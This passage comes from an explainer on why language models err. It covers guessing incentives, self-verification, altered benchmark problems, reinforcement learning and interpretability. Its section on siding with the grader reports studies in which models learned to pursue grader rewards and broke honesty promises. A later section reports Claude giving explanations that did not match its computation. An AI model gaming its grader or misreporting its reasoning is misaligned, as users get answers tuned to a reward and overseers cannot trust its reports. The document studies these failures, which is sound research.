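| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
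|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 20.6 | −56.2 | −209.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 16.0 | −4.8 | −46.4 |

o4-mini is the better model if judged by accuracy alone, but it gave more than three times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. When the prompt told both models always to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate (21.8% against 20.2%). It was less accurate in the table because it abstained more often.

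A model that is told the penalty doesn't necessarily act on it sensibly. Kalai and colleagues also tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with prompts that stated the reward for abstaining. When that reward was equivalent to a penalty of 3, all four would have scored higher by never answering.

The theorem that guessing maximises accuracy is nearly trivial. The larger claim, that hallucinations persist because models are scored on accuracy, is about how companies develop models, and the evidence for it is indirect. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found only one that gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, but they didn't train models under different scoring rules to see whether the guessing stopped.

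The same incentive exists in coding. SWE-bench gives zero both to a wrong change and to an agent's admission that it couldn't fix the issue. If reinforcement learning on test results uses the same rule, submitting a program with a 5% chance of passing earns more reward on average than admitting failure.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

Checking an answer often looks easier than producing one, which is a reason for optimism. Anybody can confirm that a completed Sudoku grid obeys the rules, even if it took an hour to fill in. A reliable checker can also filter the output of a weak producer. If one program in a thousand is correct, a perfect checker will find a correct one after a thousand attempts on average.

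In computer science, one version of this idea is the P versus NP question. P contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP contains those for which it can quickly check a proposed solution. "Quickly" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If P and NP were the same, finding a solution would never be fundamentally harder than checking one. Most computer scientists believe they differ, but nobody has proved it.

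Resolving P versus NP would still leave open how well a language model can check programs. P versus NP concerns exact checkers and the worst cases of problems that grow without limit, whereas a language model used as a judge has learned from data and makes mistakes. Suppose again that one program in a thousand is correct, and that the judge is wrong about 5% of programs, good and bad alike. Out of 1,000 programs, it will probably accept the correct one and about 50 of the 999 faulty ones, so about 98% of the programs it accepts will be wrong. Correct programs are rarer on harder tasks, so the judge has to be more accurate. Generating more programs doesn't raise the share of accepted programs that are correct, because the number of faulty programs accepted grows in proportion to the number of correct ones.

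Kalai and colleagues' proof uses the model as its own judge, accepting any answer to which it assigns a high enough probability. Such a judge can reject random errors very well and still accept every error that the model is fairly likely to make. The generation-verification gap, the difference between how well a model judges answers and how well it produces them, can be useful only if judging draws on something that producing did not. Tracing `second_largest` on [5, 5, 3] might do this, but rereading the line and finding it familiar would not.

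Judging isn't always easier to learn than producing, either. In *PAC Learning to Sample*, Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis (2026) study algorithms that see valid examples from an unknown set and must learn to produce more. They assume the security of a certain kind of digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can make. Under that assumption, they construct sets whose members an efficient algorithm can learn to recognise but no efficient algorithm can learn to produce. They also construct a case in which learning to produce is easy, but a demanding form of learning to classify, in which an adversary picks the examples, is hard. Both results are theorems about artificial sets, and they don't show which case ordinary software resembles.

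### Programs that no general checker can decide

For programs there is also an absolute limit. No procedure can take every possible program, together with a specification of what it should do, and always decide correctly whether the program meets the specification. A variant of the running example shows why:

```python
def second_largest(xs):
    run(P)
    return sorted(set(xs))[-2]
```

Here `P` is any program. If `P` stops, the function returns the right answer for every list with at least two distinct numbers, and if `P` runs forever, the function never returns. A perfect checker for `second_largest` could therefore determine whether any given program stops.

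Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a program called `halts` could. Somebody could then write another program that runs `halts` on its own code, runs forever if the result is "it stops", and stops if the result is "it runs forever". Either result would be wrong for that program, so `halts` cannot exist.

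This rules out only a checker that is right about every program, so checking particular programs can still work. One valid test is enough to show that the original `sorted(xs)[-2]` is faulty. If the specification covers only lists of three digits, a computer can try all 1,000 possible inputs. A short proof covers the repaired function on lists of any length. After `set` and `sorted`, the numbers are distinct and in ascending order, so the second from the end is the second largest, and it exists whenever the list has at least two distinct numbers. A proof checker such as Lean can confirm this kind of argument step by step, because checking that each step follows a fixed rule is much easier than finding the proof.

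Someone still has to write the specification. If they leave out the word "distinct", a sound proof will show that the faulty function meets the specification.

The limit applies to human programmers too, so it can't explain why a model fails at a task a person can do. It also doesn't force anyone to give a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues make a similar point about questions that are computationally out of reach. If asked for the contents of an encrypted message without the key, a model can validly reply "I don't know."

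### When revising makes things worse

A model that checks its work usually goes on to change it, and a change can spoil a right answer as well as repair a wrong one. Let $a$ be the share of answers that are right now. The corruption rate $c$ is the share of right answers that a revision makes wrong, and the correction rate $r$ is the share of wrong answers that it makes right. After one revision, the right answers are those that were right and survived, plus those that were wrong and got repaired:

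$$a_{\text{new}} = a(1-c) + (1-a)\,r$$

Suppose $a = 0.80$, $c = 0.05$ and $r = 0.15$. Revision then lowers accuracy, even though the model is three times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. Out of 100 answers, it spoils 4 of the 80 right ones and repairs 3 of the 20 wrong ones, which leaves an accuracy of $0.80 \times 0.95 + 0.20 \times 0.15 = 0.79$.

If the rates stay the same, further rounds reduce accuracy to 78.2%, then 77.6%, and so on. It stops changing when the losses equal the gains, which happens when $ac = (1-a)r$, or

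$$a^{*} = \frac{r}{r+c} = \frac{0.15}{0.20} = 0.75$$

Each round multiplies the remaining distance to this limit by $1 - c - r$, here 0.8. A weaker model that starts at 50% with the same two rates would improve to 55% after one round and keep rising toward 75%.

A revision therefore helps only if $r > \frac{a}{1-a}\,c$. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, notes that this requirement rises steeply with accuracy. At 75% accuracy the correction rate must be more than 3 times the corruption rate, and at 95% more than 19 times. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) describes the same effect in reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly and so have many right answers that revision could corrupt. External feedback can reduce $c$ to zero if the model revises only programs that fail a valid test, because correct programs then stay unchanged. In the example,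 this would raise accuracy to 83%.

The formula for one round is exact for any set of answers because it only counts them. The limit of $r/(r+c)$ is also a theorem, but it assumes constant rates, which has to be checked against data. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) introduced an equivalent pair of measures for self-correction. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) extended them to many rounds, treated them as constants, and reported that its data supported this. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found less consistent results in some older models. DeepSeek levelled off at 20% after one round of correction, while GPT-3.5 and Claude kept improving through the third, to 68% and 61%. One constant rate per model is hard to fit to both patterns. A plausible reason is that models correct the easy mistakes first, leaving the harder ones.

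The rates also depend as much on the procedure as on the model. Reitich had two small models solve 500 arithmetic problems, then solve them again after reading each other's worked solutions. Llama 3.2 corrected 32 answers and corrupted 114, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. Mistral corrected 263 and corrupted 10, so its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. A rate measured in one set-up is therefore a poor guide to the same model's rate in another.

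### How a weak verifier can still help

Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, prove that under certain conditions a model can benefit from checking its own work even if it is a poor verifier. In their idealised task, a model solves a problem in $n$ steps and gets each step right with probability $\mu$. One wrong step makes the answer wrong, so the model's accuracy without checking is $\mu^n$. When the model checks its work, it accepts or rejects each step as it goes, and retries a rejected step from scratch until it accepts an attempt.

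Let $e_-$ be the probability that it rejects a correct step and $e_+$ the probability that it accepts a wrong one. The step that it finally accepts is correct with probability

$$\frac{\mu(1-e_-)}{\mu(1-e_-) + (1-\mu)\,e_+}$$

This is higher than $\mu$ exactly when $e_- + e_+ < 1$. A verifier that accepts and rejects at random has error rates that sum to 1, so any verifier better than chance improves the result. With ten steps and $\mu = 0.9$, accuracy without checking is 35%. A bad verifier that rejects 30% of correct steps and accepts 60% of wrong ones raises this to about 40%. One that rejects 10% of correct steps and accepts 30% of wrong ones raises it to about 70%.

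This result is consistent with the two-rate example because the procedures differ. Yu and colleagues' model discards a rejected step and draws a new one without using the old one, so rejecting a correct step mostly just takes extra time. In an ordinary revision, the model works from its old answer and tries to change it. Suppose it wrongly rejects 10% of its right answers and spoils half of those, and that it catches 50% of its wrong answers but repairs only 30% of those. Its error rates as a verifier are 0.1 and 0.5, well within the bound, yet $c$ is 0.05 and $r$ is 0.15. Accuracy drops from 80% to 79%, as before, because the model repairs too few of the wrong answers it catches.

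Assuming unlimited fresh attempts is also optimistic. A model that has just failed at a step may well fail again, and Yu and colleagues show that it must then reject fewer correct steps. When attempts are limited, wrongful rejections also use them up quickly.

To test the theory, the researchers trained tiny models of 1 to 16 million parameters on multiplication and Sudoku. Checking steps raised accuracy on hard problems for all but the smallest models. Letting the models undo earlier steps helped in Sudoku, where a bad grid often visibly breaks a rule, but not in multiplication, where finding a mistake means redoing the calculation. Reinforcement learning then raised the multiplication scores but hardly improved the models' checking. They rejected fewer correct steps but accepted more wrong ones.

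## Experiments that alter familiar problems, and what training on tests changes

When a model writes a correct program, it may have worked the program out or reproduced something close to it from its training data, and the result looks the same either way. Researchers try to tell the two apart by altering problems that models can solve and comparing scores on the original and altered versions.

### Two kinds of alteration

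One kind of experiment changes a problem's wording but keeps its logic. For example, a request for the second-largest distinct number in a list could become a request for the second-slowest time in a swimming race, counting ties once. The same line of code solves both. A model that works from the logic should do about as well on the new version, so a lower score suggests that it relied partly on the familiar wording.

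The other kind of alteration keeps the problem's surface and changes its logic. If the request replaces "distinct" with "counting repeats", `sorted(xs)[-2]` becomes correct and the line with `set` becomes wrong, because the answer for [5, 5, 3] is now 5. A lower score is weaker evidence here, since the change may have made the problem harder. The kind of mistake is more informative. If the model still writes `set`, it has answered the old question, and an unrelated slip is unlikely to produce exactly that line.

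A model that scores about as well after both kinds of change probably isn't recalling individual solutions. It may still be using a general pattern, such as sorting a list and counting from the end, but human programmers do that too.

### The early experiments and the replies to them

McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, argued that a system trained to predict text would do better when the right answer is common text, even if frequency should not matter. They asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a simple cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. GPT-4 was right 51% of the time when the message was an ordinary sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one. When the same group tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024, it did much better, but its accuracy still ranged from 92% on the most likely messages to 47% on the least likely.

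*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, altered the school word problems in a benchmark called GSM8K. Changing the numbers lowered most models' scores, and adding an irrelevant remark lowered them by up to 65%. In the best-known example, someone picks kiwis over three days, and several models subtracted five kiwis because the problem mentioned that they were smaller than average. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov replied in 2025 that chance could explain many of the smaller drops, and that the new problems tended to have larger numbers, which makes the arithmetic harder, but neither point explains why models subtracted the kiwis. Some later small models still do worse on altered problems. *The Imitation Game* (2026), by Zhang, Liao and colleagues, reports that Qwen3-4B scored 89.8% on GSM8K but 73.2% on GSM-Plus, a version with changed numbers, new wording and irrelevant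 details.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee and colleagues, also at Apple, made several puzzles larger while keeping their rules fixed. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Reasoning models solved small versions but failed completely beyond a certain size, even with the solution procedure in the prompt. Lawsen replied that a tower of $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so the full answer for a large tower exceeded the models' output limits. Lawsen also said that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution.

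*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reran the tests. On river crossings that did have a solution, models handled more than 100 pairs of passengers. But they still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks, which takes only 255 moves, so output limits weren't the whole explanation. Later that year, Meyerson and colleagues solved the 20-disk puzzle, with its 1,048,575 moves, without an error. They used several separate model calls for each move and chose the move by vote. The models could easily work out a single move but couldn't carry out hundreds in a row without a mistake.

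### Altered programming problems

In *UniCode*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) altered programming problems in five ways. They illustrate most of these ways with the classic exercise of finding the longest rising sequence in a list of numbers, skipping numbers where necessary.

| Alteration | Example |
|---|---|
| New story | Find the longest growth period in a series of share prices |
| Changed rule | Let the sequence include equal numbers |
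| Larger input | Handle 100,000 numbers, too many for the simplest method |
| Added steps | Find the longest sequence that rises and then falls |
| Merged ideas | Combine techniques that rarely occur together, such as string handling and game theory |

Researchers built 132 new problems from ones in an early version of LiveCodeBench, a benchmark on which models had done well. Scores fell by 31.2% on average. Some models still did well when only the story changed, but all of them did much worse when the logic changed. The score of OpenAI's o4-mini fell by 37% when the input grew, and Google's Gemma 3 27B solved only 1.3% of the problems with added steps.

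Some of the wrong programs would have suited the original problem, an error Zheng and colleagues call seed-problem regression. In one original problem, the task was to find the group of numbers with the largest product in a list of at most 13. A program can try every group, since there are at most 8,192. The new version required choosing exactly $K$ numbers from a list of up to 200. Two models still wrote programs that try every group, although there are about $9 \times 10^{58}$ ways to choose 100 numbers from 200. The models seem to have relied on a familiar solution, but individual cases can't show how much of the overall drop this explains.

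Many of the new problems are also harder. A model that gets each of two steps right 80% of the time will get both right only 64% of the time, whether or not it has memorised anything. Difficulty alone can lower scores a lot. In *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 91.4% of easy contest problems and 28.6% of hard ones. Starting from problems on which models had done well also makes a drop in scores more likely, because some of those successes were probably lucky.

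The changed rules are better evidence. Allowing equal numbers in the sequence hardly makes the task harder, yet changes of this kind consistently lowered scores too. Badly posed problems seem to account for a small part of the drop. Experts judged 98.2% of a sample of 113 generated problems valid, and a check found faults in nine of 115 problems that every model had failed.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RepoReasoner*, made a smaller change. They took tests from 14 public Python projects, hid the expected results and asked models to predict them from the projects' source code. Then they changed the tests' input values, ran the code to get the new results, and asked again. The model received either exactly the files that the test uses or files that seemed relevant to a search tool.

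| Model | Exact files: original | Exact files: new inputs | Searched files: original | Searched files: new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 50.8% | 42.0% | 36.0% | 34.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 46.8% | 43.8% | 34.1% | 34.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B | 51.9% | 45.9% | 40.4% | 39.6% |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 66.6% | 58.8% | 54.1% | 51.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 62.4% | 58.4% | 53.9% | 51.9% |
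| Qwen3-235B | 60.7% | 56.3% | 50.7% | 49.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.1% | 65.0% | 58.5% | 57.2% |

With the exact files, all seven models did worse on the new inputs. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models rely partly on memory, which is plausible because the original tests are public and may well be in the training data. However, the tool that changed the inputs had instructions to design a more complex test case and to consider edge cases, so the new inputs were probably harder.

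The results with searched files also fit poorly with the memory explanation. A model that lacks some of the code it needs can't work out the result, so remembering the original result should help it more, and its scores should drop more on new inputs. Instead, the drop nearly disappeared, and one model did slightly better on the new inputs. Counting the wrong predictions that matched the original result would separate memory from difficulty better than comparing scores.

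### When a familiar form makes things worse

Familiar wording can also lower a model's score. Zhang and colleagues gave a Qwen3 model problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, but asked for the answer to one input instead of a program. The model didn't need to write a program, but it did so in 38.7% of cases. When they presented the same logic as an everyday story, such as an archivist decoding an old telegraph message, the model wrote code in only 0.7% of cases, and its accuracy rose from 23.8% to 42.2%.

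The gap was largest on hard problems. Codeforces rates problems by difficulty, with higher numbers for harder ones.

| Difficulty rating | Wrote code (original wording) | Accuracy (original wording) | Accuracy (everyday story) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 27.7% | 46.6% | 48.6% |
| 1200–1599 | 46.3% | 32.2% | 45.8% |
| 1600–1999 | 49.2% | 19.3% | 41.4% |
| 2000 and above | 44.9% | 13.0% | 40.6% |

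Zhang and colleagues infer that the model relies more on remembered patterns from programming contests as problems get harder. The figures fit this, but they measure only how often the model wrote code, not whether the code resembled a known solution.

Writing code can't be the main reason for the low scores, though. The model was right on only 27.2% of the original problems where it wrote no code, compared with 42.4% of the story versions. Stopping it from writing code would therefore have closed only about three points of the 18-point gap. The contest wording may mislead the model in other ways, or the story versions may be easier. The second explanation is plausible because accuracy on the stories hardly fell as the rating rose.

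### How much code models memorise

A more direct approach is to check whether a model reproduces particular pieces of its training data. Earlier researchers looked for copied text, but a model can also reproduce a function's behavior while changing its names and structure. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) tests for this in four models with public training data.

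The researchers chose functions with distinctive logic, such as hard-coded business rules, and gave each model the function's opening line and some of the code before it. An AI agent then ran the original function and the model's version on about ten inputs. The researchers counted a function as functionally memorised if at least 80% of the results matched, the text of the two versions differed substantially, and a reference model that hadn't trained on this code failed to match the original. The last condition is essential because any competent model could write something equivalent to `second_largest` without having seen it.

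Between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions met all three conditions, depending on the model and the data. The models reproduced another 0.3% to 1.0% almost word for word. Functional memorisation was 20% to 70% more common in the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo-3 than in the 7-billion-parameter version.

The comparison is imperfect because the reference models were mostly earlier versions of the same models. The later versions had more training overall, so some of their matches may reflect greater skill rather than memorisation. But some of the earlier versions had already seen part of the code, which hides some memorisation. Even allowing for this, the rates are low, especially given that the prompts contained the beginnings of the real files. Models do memorise distinctive logic, but they probably don't produce most of their code by recalling whole functions. This method can't separate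 memory from skill for common functions.

### Predicting what code does without running it

A model that can follow a program's logic should be able to work out what the program does with a new input. Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues tested four reasoning models on 427 short Python programs in *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025). Each program had 12 inputs, of which five were ordinary ones from existing benchmarks, five were extreme but valid, such as an empty list, and two were invalid. The models were right 85% to 98% of the time, depending on the model, the benchmark and the type of input.

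Together, the models got 5.9% of the ordinary inputs wrong and 10.8% of the extreme ones. Memorization may explain part of the difference, because the ordinary inputs came from public tests, while the researchers wrote the extreme ones themselves. But extreme inputs also tend to involve larger numbers and less common paths through the code.

The researchers then read the models' working to find the first error. In just over half of the failures, it occurred in a basic statement, such as an assignment or a sum, rather than in a loop or a condition. Gemini 2.5 Flash counted 96 items in a list of 100. In another program, it correctly worked out the string "aaayyyaba" but then answered "aaayyyaab". Claude Sonnet 4 treated a loop that never runs as one that runs eleven times. Calculation errors were the most common of the nine types the researchers identified, and giving the models a tool corrected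 58% of them.

Most of these are errors in carrying out a procedure, much like those in the Tower of Hanoi, and longer procedures have more steps where they can occur. Li, Su and Lyu (2026), in *From Laboratory to Real-World Applications*, changed the inputs of tests in larger Python projects and asked models for the resulting values. Accuracy fell sharply beyond about 600 lines of relevant code, and models lost track of the program's state beyond about 100 steps of execution. The biggest obstacle was the number of separate pieces of information the model had to combine.

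### What remains after the drop

When a problem is altered, the score a model still achieves is as informative as the drop. GPT-4.1-Mini still correctly predicted 58.8% of the results for the new inputs in *RepoReasoner*. Some of these may have been easy to guess, but the model can't have memorised results that Wang and colleagues had only just generated. A drop is therefore evidence that a model relies partly on familiar forms, not that it doesn't reason.

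Models may also score low on new problems because the problems are flawed. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that models had repeatedly failed, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026) cite this audit in *E2E-SWE*, and they repeatedly looked for and repaired such faults in their own benchmark of 186 tasks. In each task, an agent starts with an empty folder and no internet access and must write a complete program from a specification. The program counts as correct only if it passes every hidden test.

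The 13 models tested, all from 2026, solved between 11.7% and 67.7% of the tasks, and Claude Opus 5 solved the most. The tasks are based on public projects, so memorization may have helped, but the specifications and tests are new. Most of the models' programs were also much shorter than the originals, which makes wholesale copying unlikely.

A model can't solve an open mathematical problem by recalling a known solution. Nobody had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before November 2026, so the computer-checked proof by Claude and Levent Alpöge that Mowshowitz reports can't have been in Claude's training data. The model will have drawn on published techniques, as any human prover would. But a success in which a computer checks every step is poor evidence about how reliably the model notices one changed word in an ordinary request.

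### How test results change a model

In reinforcement learning on test results, how strongly an attempt changes the model depends on how the model's other attempts did. In a common version, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), an attempt earns a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails. The training program then compares it with the whole group of attempts at the same problem by computing an advantage:

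$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the group's average reward, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes the attempt's tokens more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

Suppose the model writes `second_largest` eight times, and only the two versions with `set` pass. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the two passing attempts have an advantage of about 1.7 and the other six about −0.6. The model becomes more likely to write `set` for similar requests. When it later writes a program for a user, it still has these changed probabilities but no longer has the tests.

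*Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) points out that every token in an attempt receives the same advantage, so a pointless detour in a passing attempt is reinforced as much as the step that made the attempt pass. If all eight attempts get the same reward, the advantages are all zero. This happens when they all fail, or when they all pass because the test is too easy. With [1, 2, 3] as the only test, the model would learn nothing about duplicates from a group containing only faulty and repaired versions.

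Partial credit can reduce the first of these problems. Zhang and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-8B for each correct intermediate result, using values recorded from a working program. Its average score on mathematics benchmarks rose from 66.7% to 70.5%, compared with 69.4% when they rewarded only the final answer.

The wording of the training problems also matters. Zhang and colleagues used GRPO to train one copy of Qwen3-4B on their everyday stories and another on contest problems in the original wording. On general reasoning benchmarks other than their own, training on the stories raised the average score from 62.5% to 65.0%, while training on the original wording lowered it to 58.8%. Rewarding correct answers can therefore strengthen habits that help with one kind of problem and hurt on others.

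### New solutions or likelier ones

A group of attempts with no successes gives the model nothing to learn from, so this training might only raise the probability of solutions the model can already produce. Yue and colleagues (2025) argued for this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They mainly measured pass@k, the share of problems solved by at least one of $k$ attempts. Trained models did better with one attempt, but with many attempts their base models often matched or beat them.

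To see how this can happen, suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model has a 2% chance per attempt of solving each of 100 problems. Its pass@1 is 2%, but with 256 independent attempts per problem it would solve about 99 of them. After training, it has a 90% chance per attempt on 70 of the problems and no chance on the other 30. Its pass@1 rises to 63%, but its pass@256 falls from about 99% to 70%. The trained model is far more useful to somebody who wants one answer, but it has lost some rare solutions.

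Other researchers have questioned the measure because a model may reach the right answer to a mathematics problem by luck. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition that these studies often use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct, and found that the trained models kept their lead at large values of $k$. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues trained a model for much longer than usual, and it solved some kinds of task on which its base model had failed in every attempt.

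In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured pass@256 on mathematics problems for five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Standard training lowered it by an average of 0.5 percentage points, much as Yue and colleagues would predict. Cai and colleagues then tried a different method with three rounds. In each round, they located the problems at the edge of the model's ability, trained the model on a teacher's solutions to a small number of them, and continued with GRPO. This raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models.

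Reinforcement learning can evidently build on new solutions once a model has them, but here a teacher supplied the starting point. The result supports the view that standard training, at least on small models, mostly makes existing solutions more likely. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone can discover solutions the base model never produces.

For long tasks, however, the distinction between finding new solutions and making existing ones more likely becomes less clear. A model that gets each of 100 steps right 90% of the time will complete all of them about once in 38,000 attempts, so it would almost certainly fail a pass@256 test. If training raises the success rate for each step to 99%, the model will complete the task 37% of the time. The model could already do each step, but the complete solution is new in practice. This may partly explain why training that appears to add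 little on short mathematics problems has coincided with large gains on long software tasks.

### Siding with the grader

Training on test results may also teach a model to aim for whatever the grader rewards instead of what the user wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an older experiment in which a program earned rewards for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level. The program learned to run to the right rather than to look for the coin.

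This is hard to detect in ordinary use. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Apollo Research with OpenAI, explains that the two aims lead to identical behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the user intended. If the tests for `second_largest` include duplicates, a model that aims to pass the tests and one that aims to do the job will both write the repaired line.

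The researchers therefore trained copies of a model on invented documents that set what its grader rewards against what its users or developers prefer. They gave different copies opposite accounts, then set them all the same task. The more closely a copy's behaviour followed the grader's supposed preferences, the more reward-seeking they judged the model to be. This method can detect the tendency even if the model never mentions a grader in its written reasoning.

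They applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that focused on capability and included no safety training. On several tasks, later versions sided with the grader more often than earlier ones. Late versions also broke promises to be honest when the documents had led them to expect a grader that valued finishing the task over honesty. These results are evidence about what reinforcement learning does without safety training, not about the o3 that OpenAI released. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* also reports a separate test, in which models deliberately trained to exploit flaws in their grading became much more sensitive to what the documents said the grader wanted.

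## Evidence from inside the models

Comparing a model's answers to original and altered problems gives only indirect evidence of how it reached them. Researchers who have a copy of the model can look more directly by reading every number it computes to produce each token, but most of these numbers have no obvious meaning on their own.

### How researchers trace a computation

A model passes each token through a stack of layers (Google's Gemma 3 27B has 62). Its internal state at each token is a long list of numbers, and every layer adds to those numbers. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, while neurons in the MLP layers transform the information already there. After the last layer, the model turns the list into probabilities for the next token.

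The simplest research tool is a probe, a small classifier that predicts something from the model's internal state, such as whether the model's answer will be right. A successful probe shows that the information is present. As *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) points out, this doesn't show that the rest of the model can use the information, and the probe may even have learned to compute the answer itself.

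Researchers test for causes by changing a model's internal state and observing how its output changes. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts, such as "226 − 68 =" and "21 + 17 =", and save its internal values from the second. They then rerun the first prompt, replacing one component's output with the saved version. If the model's answer shifts from 158 toward 38, that component affects the answer. In ablation, they replace the component's output with zeros or an average instead, which removes its information. They repeat such tests across the model to identify a circuit, a small set of components that reproduces most of the model's behaviour on a task even when all the others are ablated.

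### Arithmetic by many partial rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used these methods to find out how four models solve short arithmetic problems. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads bring the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where neurons in the upper half of the model build up the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the layer's neurons, are enough to do this.

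Most of these neurons follow a simple rule. One is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it makes every number in that range more probable. Others respond when the first number is even or falls within a certain range. None of these rules produces 158 by itself, but many of them make it slightly more probable, and together they make it the most likely answer. The model has neither memorised this sum nor used the procedure children learn at school.

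Switching off all neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the sums to which that rule applied by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, and lowered it less on other sums. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer, chosen to match each sum, brought accuracy close to zero.

Nikankin and colleagues also compared 50 correct sums with 50 incorrect ones. More rules matched the incorrect sums, but together those rules gave the right answer slightly less support. This fits the idea that errors occur when the combined effect of many approximate rules happens to favor a wrong answer. But the difference was small, so it explains little about why any particular sum goes wrong.

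Other researchers have found more order in the same kind of computation. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* reports that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them by combining rotations, a little like moving the hands of a clock. Goodfire's *A geometric calculator* describes a single addition mechanism that Llama 3.1 8B uses both for ordinary sums and for questions such as which day comes two days after Friday. These accounts may partly describe the same computation at different scales, since a neuron that responds to even numbers could be one piece of a regular geometric pattern. Nikankin and colleagues think such patterns are only part of the mechanism. Either way, the models have learned something more general than a list of answers, which is consistent with their partial success on altered problems.

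### Explanations that don't match the computation

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the model estimates the answer while another works out its last digit, and together they give 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing them.

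In a harder case, Claude had to compute the cosine of a large number. It claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one. When the prompt included a suggested answer, Claude worked backwards and produced intermediate steps that led to it. But Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, so Claude may have done some calculation that the researchers couldn't see.

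*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) gives a general reason for such mismatches. A model produces its explanation after the answer, in a separate computation that does not necessarily use whatever led to the answer. A model asked why it wrote `sorted(xs)[-2]` could therefore give a sensible reason that had no influence on the code.

Explanations can still be informative. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested 18 leading models to see whether each model's explanations help predict how it will answer when one detail of the question changes, such as a patient's age. The explanations often helped, and they helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This is compatible with the addition example, because a model may correctly report which facts influenced its decision without being able to describe how it did a calculation.

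### A check that runs too early

*The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) investigates why four small models, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, often fail to notice a wrong result even when they can compute the right one. The models were Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a version of it trained for mathematics, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3-Mini.

The researchers gave each model a short word problem with a solution, such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples", and asked whether the solution was valid. To create errors, they put a wrong number, such as 16, in either the equation or the final sentence. They built thousands of pairs, each with one correct and one faulty solution, and counted a pair as a success only if the model classified both correctly. For errors in the equation, success rates ranged from about 61% for the ordinary Qwen model to 99% for the mathematical one.

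The researchers then traced which components these judgements depended on. In all four models, certain attention heads in the lower and middle layers compare the digits in the equation with those in the final sentence. Bertolazzi and colleagues call them consistency heads. They can detect an error if one number is 13 and the other is 16, but not if the same wrong number appears in both places. On solutions with matching errors like these, Qwen-2.5-1.5B succeeded on only 12% of pairs, and the other models also had great difficulty.

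To test whether the consistency heads were responsible, the researchers replaced the output of six of them in Qwen on such a solution with their output on one where only the equation was wrong. The model then detected the error far more often. Doing the same with six other heads, chosen at random, didn't have this effect.

All four models could do the arithmetic, and correctly predicted the result of every equation when they had to complete it. But they compute the result mainly in the upper layers, and a probe could read the correct sum only there. The consistency heads compare digits in lower layers. A layer can use what lower layers computed for earlier tokens, but not what higher layers computed, so these heads can't use the correct sum. They could use it if the model wrote the sum out, because a written token enters at the lowest layer. This may be one reason why written working helps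 models so much.

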